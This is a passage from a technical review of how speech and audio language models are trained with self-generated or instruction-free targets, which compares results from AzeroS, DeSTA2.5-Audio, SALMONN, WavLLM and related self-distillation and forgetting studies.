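A better test would be to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their training text includes questions and answers, and then response-tune both. None of the studies discussed here did this. It would be hard to decide what to remove, because an interview, a recipe under its title and a textbook exercise all pair something like a request with something like an answer.

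### What the frozen models bring with them

In speech work, we know whether the language model was trained on instruction data. The table covers the systems discussed earlier in which a fully frozen model wrote the training answers.

| Speech or audio system | Frozen language model | Instruct model? |
|---|---|---|
| BLSP | Llama-2-7B tuned on the Alpaca data | Yes |
| AudioChatLlama | Llama-2-chat | Yes |
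| DeSTA2 | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Yes |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes |
| AzeroS | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes |
| The sound model of Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes |

These systems avoid new speech instruction data, but the language model inside them has already been instruction-tuned on text. This tuning is easiest to trace in BLSP, whose language model was trained on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. The Qwen models' pretraining data may also have included instruction data, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that the earlier Qwen 1.5 models' did.

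Someone building a speech model does save work, because the text tuning is already done and anyone can reuse it. But the success of these systems doesn't show that a language model can handle new tasks without instruction tuning. Even when Lu and colleagues compared different models for writing the training answers, all of them were instruct models.

The argument for instruction-free tuning doesn't require an instruct model. Zhou and colleagues claim that if speech and text lead to the same output without an instruction, they will lead to the same output with any instruction. A base model might respond to a typed request for a tiramisu recipe with another request, this time for a cake recipe. If the claim held perfectly for that model, it would respond to a spoken request in the same way, and the resulting speech model would be of little use as an assistant.

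No system in the table uses a base model as its frozen model, so the closest evidence is indirect. Honovich and colleagues' score fell sharply when an untuned GPT-3 wrote the answers, though much of the drop probably came from the model not stopping when an answer was finished. SpeechCombine could still detect emphasis without its instruction weights when the prompt included worked examples, but its language model had been trained on speech and so wasn't frozen.

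A frozen base model might do better than the tiramisu example suggests. The BLSP experiment with transcripts showed that an adapter can pass on a signal about the task as well as the words. If a base model wrote answers with URIAL's worked examples in the prompt, an adapter trained on those answers might learn to prompt the model to answer spoken questions. But the adapter might learn to prompt only for that one style of reply.

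### How new the test tasks are

Success on unseen tasks is less impressive if those tasks resemble the tuning data. *The Right Time Matters* tested the effect of similarity by tuning Llama-2-7B on examples from 1,600 tasks and measuring its loss on other tasks. It represented the meaning of each example as a vector and used these vectors to sort the training examples by similarity to the test set. Loss fell fastest and furthest when the most similar examples came first, and most slowly when they came last.

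The similarity of the examples mattered as well as their order. In one experiment, two runs began with the same dissimilar examples. Halfway through, one switched to similar examples, and its loss dropped below the other's. Sorting individual examples also worked better than sorting whole tasks, which suggests that an example can help with a test task even if it is labeled as a different task. Splitting the data by task name may therefore leave useful near-matches in the training set.

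The researchers conclude that this generalisation isn't truly "zero-shot". But their evidence comes from only a few runs on one model, and lower loss doesn't always mean better answers. They leave open whether similarity can predict how well a model will do on new data.

Similarity between pretraining data and a task may not explain how well a model performs on it. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) measured how closely pretraining data resembled the tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult tests. They used word frequencies, embeddings and how predictable the text was to a model. They found no statistically significant correlation between any of these measures and accuracy after correcting for the number of comparisons. The strongest correlation, for the instruction-tuned model Flan-T5, narrowly missed the significance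 threshold. They also tuned a T5 model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and found that it did no better on test examples that closely resembled its tuning data than on other examples.

One of their examples shows why similarity to the pretraining data can fail to predict accuracy. It is easy to tell whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, but close to impossible to tell whether it was posted before or after noon, although the posts are just as similar to the pretraining data. When they kept the task the same and changed only the language, similarity did correlate with accuracy.

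The two studies are compatible. *The Right Time Matters* kept the test set fixed and changed the training data, while Yauney and colleagues compared tests that differed in difficulty. Training data similar to a task can improve a model's performance on that task, even if similarity doesn't predict which of two tasks the model will do better on.

A narrower measure may work better than general resemblance. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) counted how often related phrases from a task's inputs and outputs appeared together in the pretraining data. Pythia models with more than 410 million parameters generally did better on tasks where such pairs were more common. This could reflect memorisation, but more relevant text could also help a model generalise.

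The base model's performance is another possible predictor. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models on 37 of FLAN's datasets. They compared each tuned model, given no examples, with its base model, given examples in the prompt. The tuned models' scores across tasks correlated significantly with the base models' scores and depended on which kinds of task the tuning data covered. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what both kinds of model can do. The correlation fits that view, but it could also arise because some tasks are easier for any language model.

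For speech, Shao and colleagues say that AIR-Bench "primarily evaluates in-domain, seen tasks", and their scores support this. AzeroS's second training stage used labels for gender, emotion and age, all of which AIR-Bench tests.

| AIR-Bench speech task | After first stage (%) | After second stage (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 30.47 | 86.75 | 56.3 |
| Age | 34.60 | 61.30 | 26.7 |
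| Emotion | 46.40 | 71.45 | 25.1 |
| Language spoken | 76.20 | 84.80 | 8.6 |
| Speaker's intent | 81.80 | 85.60 | 3.8 |
| Named entities | 72.40 | 73.60 | 1.2 |

Almost 90% of the total gain comes from the three attributes in the training labels. AzeroS never trained on AIR-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the instructions were new to it, but it had already trained on the voice attributes it needed to recognize.

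Lu and colleagues' results on a wider benchmark, the 180-task Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2, fit this pattern. DeSTA2.5-Audio had the best average of the audio models they compared, but it did worse than a cascade in areas such as hearing disorders and phonetics. They attribute this to a shortage of the relevant attributes in its training data.

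## Does training with an instruction make a model worse at new ones?

Shao and colleagues train AzeroS without instructions to save the cost of spoken instruction data, and also because, they argue, instructions do harm. If every training recording comes with a request for a transcript, the adapter only has to pass on what a transcript needs. Tone of voice doesn't help with that, so the adapter can drop it, and it will then be missing when someone asks how the speaker sounded.

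They also expect the model to take a shortcut. When the instruction makes the answer fairly predictable, training may lead the model to rely on the instruction and make little use of the recording. The model could then answer wrongly when the recording differs from what the instruction suggests. With no instruction, the adapter has to capture everything in the recording, because the answer could depend on any part of it.

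### Transcribing, repeating and answering

To test this, Shao and colleagues trained three versions of the adapter that handles words, using the same 3,548 hours of speech and the same frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows what each version had to produce for the recording "what shall we do if they suddenly walk in on us".

| Instruction in training | Training target for this recording | VoiceBench, overall |
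|---|---|---|
| One of a set of transcription prompts | The bare transcript, 11 words | 22.26 |
| "Repeat the above content" | Qwen's reply, which repeats the instruction and then the question | 57.89 |
| None | Qwen's reply, about 140 words of advice on privacy | 68.70 |

A score of 22.26 is close to the bottom of the scale, since the worst mark for an open answer counts as 20 out of 100. The first version got 24.62% on four-option science questions, about what guessing would give. It refused 3.46% of harmful requests, while the version trained without instructions refused 98.27%.

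Most of the improvement came without removing the instruction. The first two versions were both trained on requests to reproduce the speaker's words, but the second replaced the human transcript with Qwen's reply. That change accounts for 36 of the 46 points between the first version and the third. Qwen's reply isn't always an exact copy. In one Chinese example, the speaker says that "we" have a famous tourist city and that "I" have never been to a nearby mountain, and Qwen changes both pronouns to "you". Shao and colleagues think such variations make the adapter less likely to learn rigid transcription.

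The other 11 points can't all be credited to removing the instruction, because the targets changed too. In the example, the new target is roughly nine times as long, and its content depends much more on what the speaker meant. A fairer test would compare equally long and varied answers with and without an instruction. BLSP comes closest to the half of that test that uses an instruction. It was trained with only one instruction, to continue the text, but its targets varied, and it could still follow other instructions afterwards. The adapter that Wang and colleagues trained only on transcripts did not keep that ability, even though they used 100 different instructions written by GPT-4.

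VoiceBench's format also gives the third version an advantage, because the questions are spoken with no written instruction, as in that version's training. The other two versions always trained with an instruction alongside the recording. AIR-Bench puts a written question after the recording, so it would be a better test of new instructions, but Shao and colleagues don't report it for these three versions. A model that answers spoken questions well may still not follow written instructions, as with the version of DiVA that usually ignored written requests for a translation.

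The two proposed harms also don't explain the score of 22.26. VoiceBench depends on the words, which an adapter trained on transcripts has to pass on. In the BLSP experiment with transcripts, the model ignored the instruction rather than the recording. Its internal vectors for the same recording had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99 across four different instructions, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

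The adapter in these systems never receives the instruction, so it pushes the model towards transcribing even when the instruction is for a different task. The same explanation fits the system built by Yadav and colleagues, in which removing one blank vector restored translation.

### Describing the voice or just responding

Shao and colleagues also compared two versions of AzeroS's second stage, which trains the adapter for the speaker's voice. One version had the instruction "Describe all the information you can hear" and the other had none.

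| Test | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench, overall | 72.22 | 72.27 |
| AIR-Bench, speech questions (%) | 75.09 | 77.68 |
| Gender (%) | 74.85 | 83.18 |
| Age (%) | 57.20 | 64.00 |
| Emotion (%) | 73.10 | 74.60 |
| Speaker's intent (%) | 87.20 | 86.10 |

The tie on VoiceBench is weak evidence about instructions in general, because both versions contain the same frozen adapter for words, trained without instructions in the first stage. The tie does show that a later stage with one fixed instruction doesn't necessarily undo that training.

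Almost all of the AIR-Bench gap comes from gender and age, which the feature-loss argument does not easily explain. Qwen's description of the "walk in on us" recording includes the speaker's gender and mood (male and happy), so an adapter trained on such descriptions has to pass that information on. If training with an instruction preserves only the features that the instruction requires, training with this one should have preserved gender.

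Shao and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller here than in the three-way test because AIR-Bench mostly covers tasks the model has seen, where better generalisation matters less. That doesn't explain why gender shows the largest difference. Their concern about shortcuts fits the gender result somewhat better, because the description opens with stock phrases about an audio tag and its metadata, which Qwen could learn to predict without using the recording. The word "male" still depends on the voice, though. Some of the gap may also be noise, since they report only one run of each version.

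### Overfitting after training on many tasks

Transcription is a single task, so the 22.26 doesn't show what broad curated tuning would do. Two earlier speech models are more informative. *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) connected speech and sound encoders to Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter instruct model. The training updated an adapter and a LoRA, a small set of weights added to a language model whose original weights stay fixed. The system was pretrained on transcripts and audio captions, then trained on 12 tasks with about 4,400 hours of audio.

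It learned some things that it hadn't practised. The only translation in its training was from English to Chinese, but it translated English speech into German and Japanese better than a cascade with the same language model. Tasks further from the training set went badly. Asked for a story about a recording, it never wrote one, and tended to respond as if the instruction had been a familiar one, such as a request for a caption. Tang and colleagues call this task over-fitting and explain it with Bayes' rule:

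$$P(Y \mid X, I) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)\; P(I \mid Y, X)}{P(I \mid X)}$$

*X* is the recording, *I* is the instruction and *Y* is an answer. The first factor in the numerator is how likely the answer is given only the recording, and the second reflects how well the answer fits the instruction. Suppose that, without an instruction, the model gives a caption a probability of 0.9 and a story 0.001, and that a request for a story is 100 times as probable given the story as given the caption. Given that request, the caption is still nine times as likely as the story, because 0.9 × 1 is nine times 0.001 × 100.

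This equation holds for any probability distribution, so it can't explain by itself why the model fails. The evidence comes from measurements by Tang and colleagues, who found that captions were more predictable than stories even when the instruction was to write a story.

Halving the strength of the LoRA weights let the model write stories again but made it worse at the tasks it was trained on. Tang and colleagues therefore had the model write 12 stories at half strength, restored the full strength, and trained it on the stories for 12 steps, one story per step.

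| Untrained task | Instructions followed before the 12 stories (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a spoken question | 29 | 98 |
| Extracting details such as names from speech | 77 | 99 |
| Writing a story about a recording | 0 | 100 |
| Answering a spoken question about background sounds | 4 | 73 |

The error rate for transcribing clear audiobooks stayed at 2.1%, but one measure of caption quality fell from 47.6 to 40.3. A model can also follow an instruction and still answer incorrectly. Accuracy on spoken questions rose only from 19% to 41%, compared with 77% for the cascade.

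In the controls, training on long transcripts left story writing at 0%, so length alone wasn't enough. Training on stories as text, without the recordings, raised it only to 3%. But it reached 100% when Tang and colleagues trained the LoRA weights on the stories and left the adapter unchanged. The adapter must already have been passing the language model the information needed to write the stories, so feature loss in the adapter can't have caused this failure.

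A few long, varied answers fixed the problem without removing the instruction. Even so, Tang and colleagues' explanation supports AzeroS's method better than the suitcase argument does. Training without an instruction works directly on *P*(*Y* | *X*), the model's response to the recording alone. Using the frozen model's own replies as targets keeps that response close to what it would be for text, so no single kind of answer dominates.

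In *WavLLM*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA weights in Llama-2-7B-chat on transcription, translation, questions about recordings and several other tasks. When a request combined several tasks, the model followed only 26.25% of the instructions, and if one of the tasks was transcription, it might do only that. They attribute this to the large amount of training data with repetitive prompts, and reduced the overfitting with more curated instructions.

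Hu and colleagues added a second training stage with 2,900 hours of speech and requests that combine tasks, along with a small network that adjusts the strength of the LoRA weights to suit each instruction. The model then followed 92.50% of instructions. Most of the improvement came from the new data. In a related experiment, training on all the data at once, without the network, reached 85.50%. Splitting the training into two stages raised that to 90.25%, and adding the network raised it to 92.75%. The test requests were new, but they combined kinds of task that were all in the training data. Hu and colleagues judged by hand whether the model had followed instructions, but they did this for only a tenth of the test recordings.

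Varied wording helped as well. Hu and colleagues trained WavLLM on many prompts for each task, written by GPT-4. On transcription prompts not used in its training, WavLLM's error rate stayed at 2.0%, while the error rate of the 7-billion-parameter SALMONN rose from 2.4% to 81.8%. The 13-billion-parameter SALMONN's error rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.5%.

Broad curated tuning still made a model worse at some tasks. WavLLM correctly answered 57% of general questions that people asked aloud, while a cascade that gave the same language model a transcript answered 78%. WavLLM did better than the cascade on questions about a recording, answering 67.55% correctly against 59.30% on an English listening exam that was not in its training data.

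Fan and colleagues provide some support for the feature-loss argument. After training on transcripts alone, AlignFormer performed at about chance (50.15%) when judging whether two clips had the same speaker, and it identified emotion correctly in 31.18% of clips. Further training the adapter on WavLLM's instruction data, with both the speech encoder and the language model frozen, raised those scores to 71.49% and 66.08%. AlignFormer had already answered in the requested format every time, so format can't explain the gains. The encoder still contained information about the voice, but the adapter passed it on in a usable form only after training with a wider range of instructions.

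### One prompt or thousands

If one instruction makes an adapter too selective, it could be removed or replaced with many. Lu and colleagues tested using many instructions while developing DeSTA2.5-Audio. They had Llama3.1-8B-Instruct write the targets for 500,000 examples, either in response to varied prompts from their pool of thousands or always in response to "What can you hear from the audio?"

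| Test | One prompt | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SAKURA, direct questions (%) | 55.95 | 72.45 |
| SAKURA, reasoning questions (%) | 49.85 | 61.25 |
| Dynamic-SUPERB, 48 tasks (%) | 61.71 | 66.10 |
| MMAU, speech, sound and music (%) | 50.10 | 54.40 |
| Speech-IFEval, format instructions (%) | 90.09 | 91.51 |

Varied prompts did better on every test, most clearly on direct questions about a sound. The single prompt made the model less accurate but barely affected how well it followed format instructions, so it didn't cause the kind of failure that transcription does. The lower accuracy is a little surprising, because a request for everything audible should keep more information than most narrower requests. Llama's answers to it may leave out details that a more specific prompt would bring up, or the model may need practice at picking out one detail. On tasks about the speaker's identity,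 however, the single prompt scored 3 points higher.

Fan and colleagues also found that variety helped, in a small experiment with an ordinary adapter trained on transcripts. With one written instruction placed before the recording, the model followed 15% of instructions for unseen tasks. Replacing it with a synthesised spoken version raised this to 34%, and using several spoken versions raised it to 46%. All of these training instructions asked for a transcript, and the model scored zero on the listening exam in all three cases.

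Neither Lu and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues compare training on thousands of instructions with training on none, using the same data. Comparing their finished models doesn't answer the question either, because the two systems contain different language models and the reported scores for one of them conflict. Shao and colleagues report VoiceBench scores of 66.04 for DeSTA2.5-Audio and 73.13 for AzeroS, but Lu and colleagues report 74.52 for DeSTA2.5-Audio. Lu and colleagues used a system prompt telling the model to act as a voice assistant, which may account for part of the difference between its two scores.

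### What a proof would need

Shao and colleagues describe instruction-free training as giving the "theoretically best" generalisation to unseen tasks. They support this with an informal argument that the adapter can only reproduce the unprompted reply by passing on everything in the recording. To turn that into a theorem, they would need several assumptions:

- The text description that Qwen answers contains everything a later instruction might ask about. Labels for gender, age and emotion leave out a great deal.
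- Without an instruction, the language model responds differently to any two inputs that some instruction would tell apart. This has to hold for every set of vectors the adapter could produce, including ones that resemble no text.
- A small mismatch without an instruction stays small when someone adds one. Training never makes the match perfect.
- The match carries over from the training recordings to new ones.

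Shao and colleagues treat the first two as design goals, and their paper doesn't prove either. They also say that the adapter's vectors should become indistinguishable from text embeddings to the language model. Lu and colleagues tested a similar idea in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which did train with prompts. At each layer of the language model, they checked whether the internal vector for a recording was closest to the one for a correct description, such as "The speaker is a male". Accuracy stayed near chance in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 22, so they conclude that speech and text come together deep inside the model and not at its input. This evidence is limited because they read the vector at the end of the input, where early layers may not yet have gathered the content, even when the input is text.

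Even with all four assumptions, a proof would not make instruction-free training better than a mixture. Let *L*₀ be the loss without an instruction and *Lᵢ* the loss with instruction *i*, with the frozen model writing the targets in each case. If some adapter minimises all of these losses at once, then

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[L_0(\theta) + \sum_i L_i(\theta)\Big] \subseteq \arg\min_{\theta} L_0(\theta)$$

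Any adapter that is best for the mixture is then also best without an instruction, and it also matches the text model on the instructions in the mixture. Instruction-free training could still work better in practice, where data and computing power are limited, but only experiments can show that. Shao and colleagues tried a mixture in only one case, with a language model whose unprompted replies left out details of the voice. Adding answers to an instruction improved the results.

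## Must the answers come from the model being extended?

AzeroS, DeSTA2.5-Audio and BLSP all train on answers that their own language model wrote. Lu and colleagues argue that it is usually a mistake to use a different model's answers, even if that model is larger or newer and would probably write better ones. Models differ in phrasing, length and emphasis, so an adapter trained on another model's answers has to learn that model's style as well as what is in the recording. If the frozen model wrote the answers itself, the adapter only has to learn what is in the recording. Lu and colleagues say that learning another model's style interferes with learning to interpret audio and gradually overwrites what the language model knows.

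A frozen language model answers typed questions exactly as it did before, so "overwrites" is too strong. But when the input is speech, the adapter's vectors could push the model into a way of answering that isn't its own, much as adapters trained on transcripts push it into transcribing, and keep it from using what it knows. Text-only tuning changes the model's weights, so the abilities themselves can weaken.

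### Three answers to one description

Lu and colleagues gave three instruct models the same description of a three-second clip, in which a woman says "If not me, then who?" sadly, slowly and very quietly. They prompted each model to give the core of the clip briefly. Llama3.1's response described a melancholic tone and someone questioning their identity and purpose. Qwen2.5's response repeated the woman's words and listed her sadness, volume, speed and pitch. Gemma3's response described a sad woman who questions her worth.

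These answers differ in content as well as style. Llama's answer leaves out the speaker's sex and her words, while Qwen's includes both. Training an adapter on Qwen's answer would therefore teach it to pass on more details of the voice. If style didn't matter, Qwen's answers might be the better training data for any language model.

### Changing only the writer

Lu and colleagues tested this with 500,000 of DeSTA2.5-Audio's training examples. They kept the recordings, descriptions, prompts and training settings fixed and changed only which model wrote the answers. The perplexity figures are for the language model inside the system, and a lower figure means that model assigns the answers a higher probability. In the two LoRA rows, the language model is not fully frozen.

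| Language model in the system | Writer of the answers | Perplexity | Dynamic-SUPERB, 48 tasks (%) | MMAU (%) | SAKURA, direct (%) | SAKURA, reasoning (%) | Speech-IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.1-8B | 1.61 | 66.10 | 54.40 | 72.45 | 61.25 | 91.51 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.1-70B | 2.20 | 69.44 | 52.00 | 75.70 | 67.35 | 89.73 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.54 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
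| Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-12B | 4.85 | 58.18 | 47.50 | 52.70 | 32.25 | 90.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.27 | 69.94 | 57.30 | 78.30 | 68.65 | 88.49 |
| Llama3.1-8B with LoRA | Llama3.1-8B | 1.61 | 66.52 | 55.50 | 71.50 | 64.85 | 91.17 |
| Llama3.1-8B with LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.54 | 69.43 | 55.60 | 58.75 | 52.85 | 84.07 |

When trained on Qwen's answers, the Llama system began to produce repetitive or meaningless text after the fourth of ten passes through the data. The system built on Qwen learned from the same answers and got the best scores in the table on four of the five tests, so the answers were not bad in themselves. This contrast is the study's best evidence that a mismatch between the model that writes the answers and the model being extended does harm.

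Training the Llama system on Gemma's answers instead of Llama's own lowered its scores by 20 points on direct questions about a sound and 29 on reasoning questions, but by less than a point on following format instructions. Given this pattern, it seems more likely that the adapter learned less about sound than that the main harm was to old abilities. Lu and colleagues' comparison of internal vectors for recordings and descriptions supports this. Using these vectors to match animal sounds to descriptions gave the right match 65.4% of the time after training on Llama's own answers, 26.2% with Gemma's and 15.2% with Qwen's, where chance is 11.1%. However, some information reached the language model and went unused. After training on Gemma's answers, the vectors gave the right match for the speaker's gender 83.4% of the time, but the system's written answers were right only 62.4% of the time.

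Perplexity doesn't fully predict the damage. Gemma's answers had higher perplexity under Llama than Qwen's did, but only Qwen's led to a collapse. A collapse can also depend on settings such as the learning rate, and Lu and colleagues report only one set of results for each combination.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama is an exception to Lu and colleagues' argument. Its answers beat the smaller Llama's own on three of the five tests, including by 6 points on reasoning questions, and lost on MMAU and Speech-IFEval. These results contradict the claim in their introduction that self-generated targets "consistently outperform" those from other models, even larger ones. The larger Llama belongs to the same family and writes in a fairly similar way, so the quality of its answers may have outweighed a small mismatch in style.

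Adding LoRA prevented the collapse with Qwen's answers and raised the Dynamic-SUPERB score above that of the runs with Llama's own answers. But reasoning was 12 points worse than with Llama's own answers and LoRA, and the Speech-IFEval score was about 10% below that of Llama working from text. With Llama's own answers, LoRA made little difference. Lu and colleagues conclude that the LoRA weights mostly absorb the other model's style. That could also explain why SALMONN could write stories again when its developers halved the strength of its LoRA weights.

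### Human answers and surprising tokens

Text-only work has found a similar effect with human answers. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tuned instruct models on either Python problems or competition maths, then tested them on both, as well as on school maths, science questions and database queries. To produce the self-written training answers, the model attempted each problem 32 times, and a program kept the correct attempt with the lowest perplexity under that model. In another version, the model rephrased the human solution.

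The table shows relative changes for Llama 3 8B Instruct. "Other tasks" is the average over the four tasks that the model wasn't tuned on.

| Training answers | Tuned on Python: Python (%) | Tuned on Python: other tasks (%) | Tuned on maths: maths (%) | Tuned on maths: other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | −2.2 | −34.7 | −17.8 | −14.1 |
| Human solutions, rephrased by the model | −9.6 | −5.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
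| The model's own solutions | +1.6 | +3.1 | +9.6 | +0.3 |
| Human solutions, surprising tokens masked | +3.2 | −0.2 | +6.4 | −0.3 |

Training on human solutions made the model worse even at the task it was trained on. For the Python problems, the human solutions had an average perplexity of 4.83, compared with 1.69 for the rephrased solutions and 1.16 for the model's own.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from changes in how the models format their answers. The scoring program for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, only accepts a number written after four hash signs. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.6% to 18.5% after tuning on human Python solutions, and a Mistral model's fell from 31.7% to zero after tuning on human maths solutions. The zero looks more like a failure to use the required format than a complete loss of arithmetic ability.

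To find out whether surprising tokens were the cause, Wu and colleagues kept the human solutions but trained only on the tokens that the untuned model already found fairly likely:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j\,:\;p_0(y_j \mid x,\,y_{<j})\,\ge\,1/\tau} \log p_\theta\big(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j}\big)$$

Here *p*₀ is the model before tuning and *x* is the problem. A single token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so with the threshold τ set to 2.5, training skips every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.4. One human solution begins "Denote the roots", while Llama's own begins with "Let". If Llama gave "Denote" a probability of 0.05, the token's perplexity would be 20 and training would skip it. The threshold removed between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens, and the model kept its other abilities about as well as when it was trained on its own solutions.

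The controls make this result harder to interpret. When Wu and colleagues tuned Gemma 2 2B on all the tokens of the human Python solutions, its performance on other tasks fell by 38.2%. Masking the most surprising quarter of the tokens eliminated this loss, but masking a random quarter reduced it to 8.6%, and masking the most predictable quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Masking any of the three quarters therefore prevented most of the loss, and Wu and colleagues don't explain why. How surprising the masked tokens were accounts only for the rest. It mattered more for Python performance, which stayed level when the surprising tokens were masked and fell by 16% to 19% in the two controls.

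Masking may also protect a model partly because the model learns very little from the masked data. In Llama, tuning with masked human solutions changed the weights about a thirtieth as much as tuning with the full solutions, and accuracy on the Python problems rose by only about 2 percentage points. But small updates don't fully explain the protection. When Wu and colleagues trained on all the tokens, using stronger weight decay and dropout to keep the weight change similarly small, performance on other tasks still fell by 3.5% to 11%.

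### Closeness matters more than authorship

If unfamiliar answers cause the damage, answers can come from another source as long as they are close to what the model would have written. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this with a small image network that had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The network could name any even digit for an even image, so many different sets of labels were completely correct. Forgetting of an earlier task depended on the KL divergence between the tuned and original networks, measured on the new task. A curve based on that divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and 71% in experiments with language models.

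They then calculated which set of correct labels was closest to the network's original behaviour. Training on those fixed labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from its own attempts. The reduced forgetting can't have depended on the network writing its own labels, because it hadn't written these. That fits the good results with answers from the larger Llama.

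As a model is tuned, its answers can also drift away from those it wrote beforehand. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama and Qwen models on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B, on correct answers that each model had written before training, or with reinforcement learning. Training on the larger model's answers could improve instruction following more than reinforcement learning did, but it caused the most forgetting. Training on a model's own answers caused less forgetting, but still more than reinforcement learning for a similar gain. Forgetting fell substantially when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

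Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of fresh answers with a simulation. They represent the model as a distribution with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on fixed samples from the target moved probability away from the old peak, and the overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.12. Training on the distribution's own samples shifted the new peak into place and left the old one mostly intact. But when the distribution had only one peak, training on its own samples caused slightly more forgetting than training on fixed ones.

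Training a speech adapter doesn't make the language model's answers outdated, because the model stays frozen and would give the same answers to text after training as before.

### Learning from a copy with more context

A model can often do a task much better with extra text in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Context distillation uses the model with that text as a teacher for a copy without it. In on-policy self-distillation, the copy writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as an option when a suitable stronger teacher is unavailable or too expensive. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, write the loss as

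$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t})\,\Big\|\; p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c,\, x,\, y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

where *c* is the extra context and *y* is an answer that the student wrote without it. The set-up resembles speech training, except that the student has to store the missing information in its weights instead of getting it from a recording.

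In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the extra context is an expert's answer to the same question. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them with the expert's answer in its prompt. It still phrased its answers largely in its own way, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model tuned directly on the experts' answers.

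Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. On direct questions, self-distillation scored 89% and ordinary tuning 80%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, the scores were 98% and 80%. The difference was larger for Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, when the training data gave answers to medical questions but no reasoning. Ordinary tuning shortened the model's responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation kept most of the length and raised accuracy to 43.7%. Self-distillation avoids making the model copy a style unlike its own, but it still requires answers from experts.

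Ye and colleagues had the model write the extra context itself. It attempted some problems and drew general lessons from them without seeing the correct answers, and they then trained those lessons into its weights. For Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they selected the most useful lessons by testing them on other puzzles. Training on these lessons raised the success rate from 9.4% to 53.9%, while the score on IFEval, which tests formatting instructions, fell from 82.8% to 82.4%. The older method, which trains on the teacher's answers, did nearly as well, at 51.6% and 82.3%. Using the student's own answers helped retention more in another test, where models learned the contents of a safety prompt. Accuracy on medical questions was about 4 points higher than with the older method.

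Most of these results concern keeping old abilities, not gaining new ones on untrained tasks. *MixSD* (2026) tests the two separately by teaching models invented operations on numbers. The untrained operations are simple, such as reversing a number, and a model can work them out from ten examples in the prompt. Its method builds each training answer token by token. With probability λ, the model generates the next token without the correct answer in its prompt. Otherwise, it generates the token with the correct answer in its prompt.

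| Training | Qwen3-4B, trained operations (%) | Qwen3-4B, untrained operations (%) | Qwen3-8B, trained operations (%) | Qwen3-8B, untrained operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 78.2 | 2.9 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary tuning on template solutions | 72.6 | 1.4 | 86.9 | 2.4 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 90.9 | 55.4 | 80.0 | 25.2 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 89.1 | 67.8 | 89.1 | 28.6 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 56.6 | 79.0 | 52.0 | 31.6 |

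Ordinary tuning almost eliminated performance on the untrained operations. The self-generated targets preserved much more of it, but only one score rose above the starting level, and by less than a point. At λ = 0.5, the models also learned the trained operations less well, which explains some of the protection.

Self-distillation can also do more harm than ordinary tuning. When the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned invented facts, its average on five general benchmarks fell from 56.5% to 14.3% with ordinary tuning and to 5.1% with on-policy self-distillation. MixSD with λ = 0.5 kept it at 40.3%. On programming, however, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that self-distillation preserved other abilities better than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Tuning the model on the self-teacher's answers taught it less and caused more forgetting than having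 the self-teacher score the model's own attempts.

The extra context can come from another model without much added harm. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) used a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher and gave it worked solutions, feedback or reworded questions, written either by a larger model or by Qwen itself. How far the student moved from its starting point depended much more on the kind of context than on which model wrote it. Average accuracy on other benchmarks fell in most cases, but never by more than 3 points. But on a logic test, accuracy after training with worked solutions varied by 42 points depending on where the solutions came from. In every case the frozen copy scored the tokens, so using another model's text changed the teacher's context without training the student to imitate that text.

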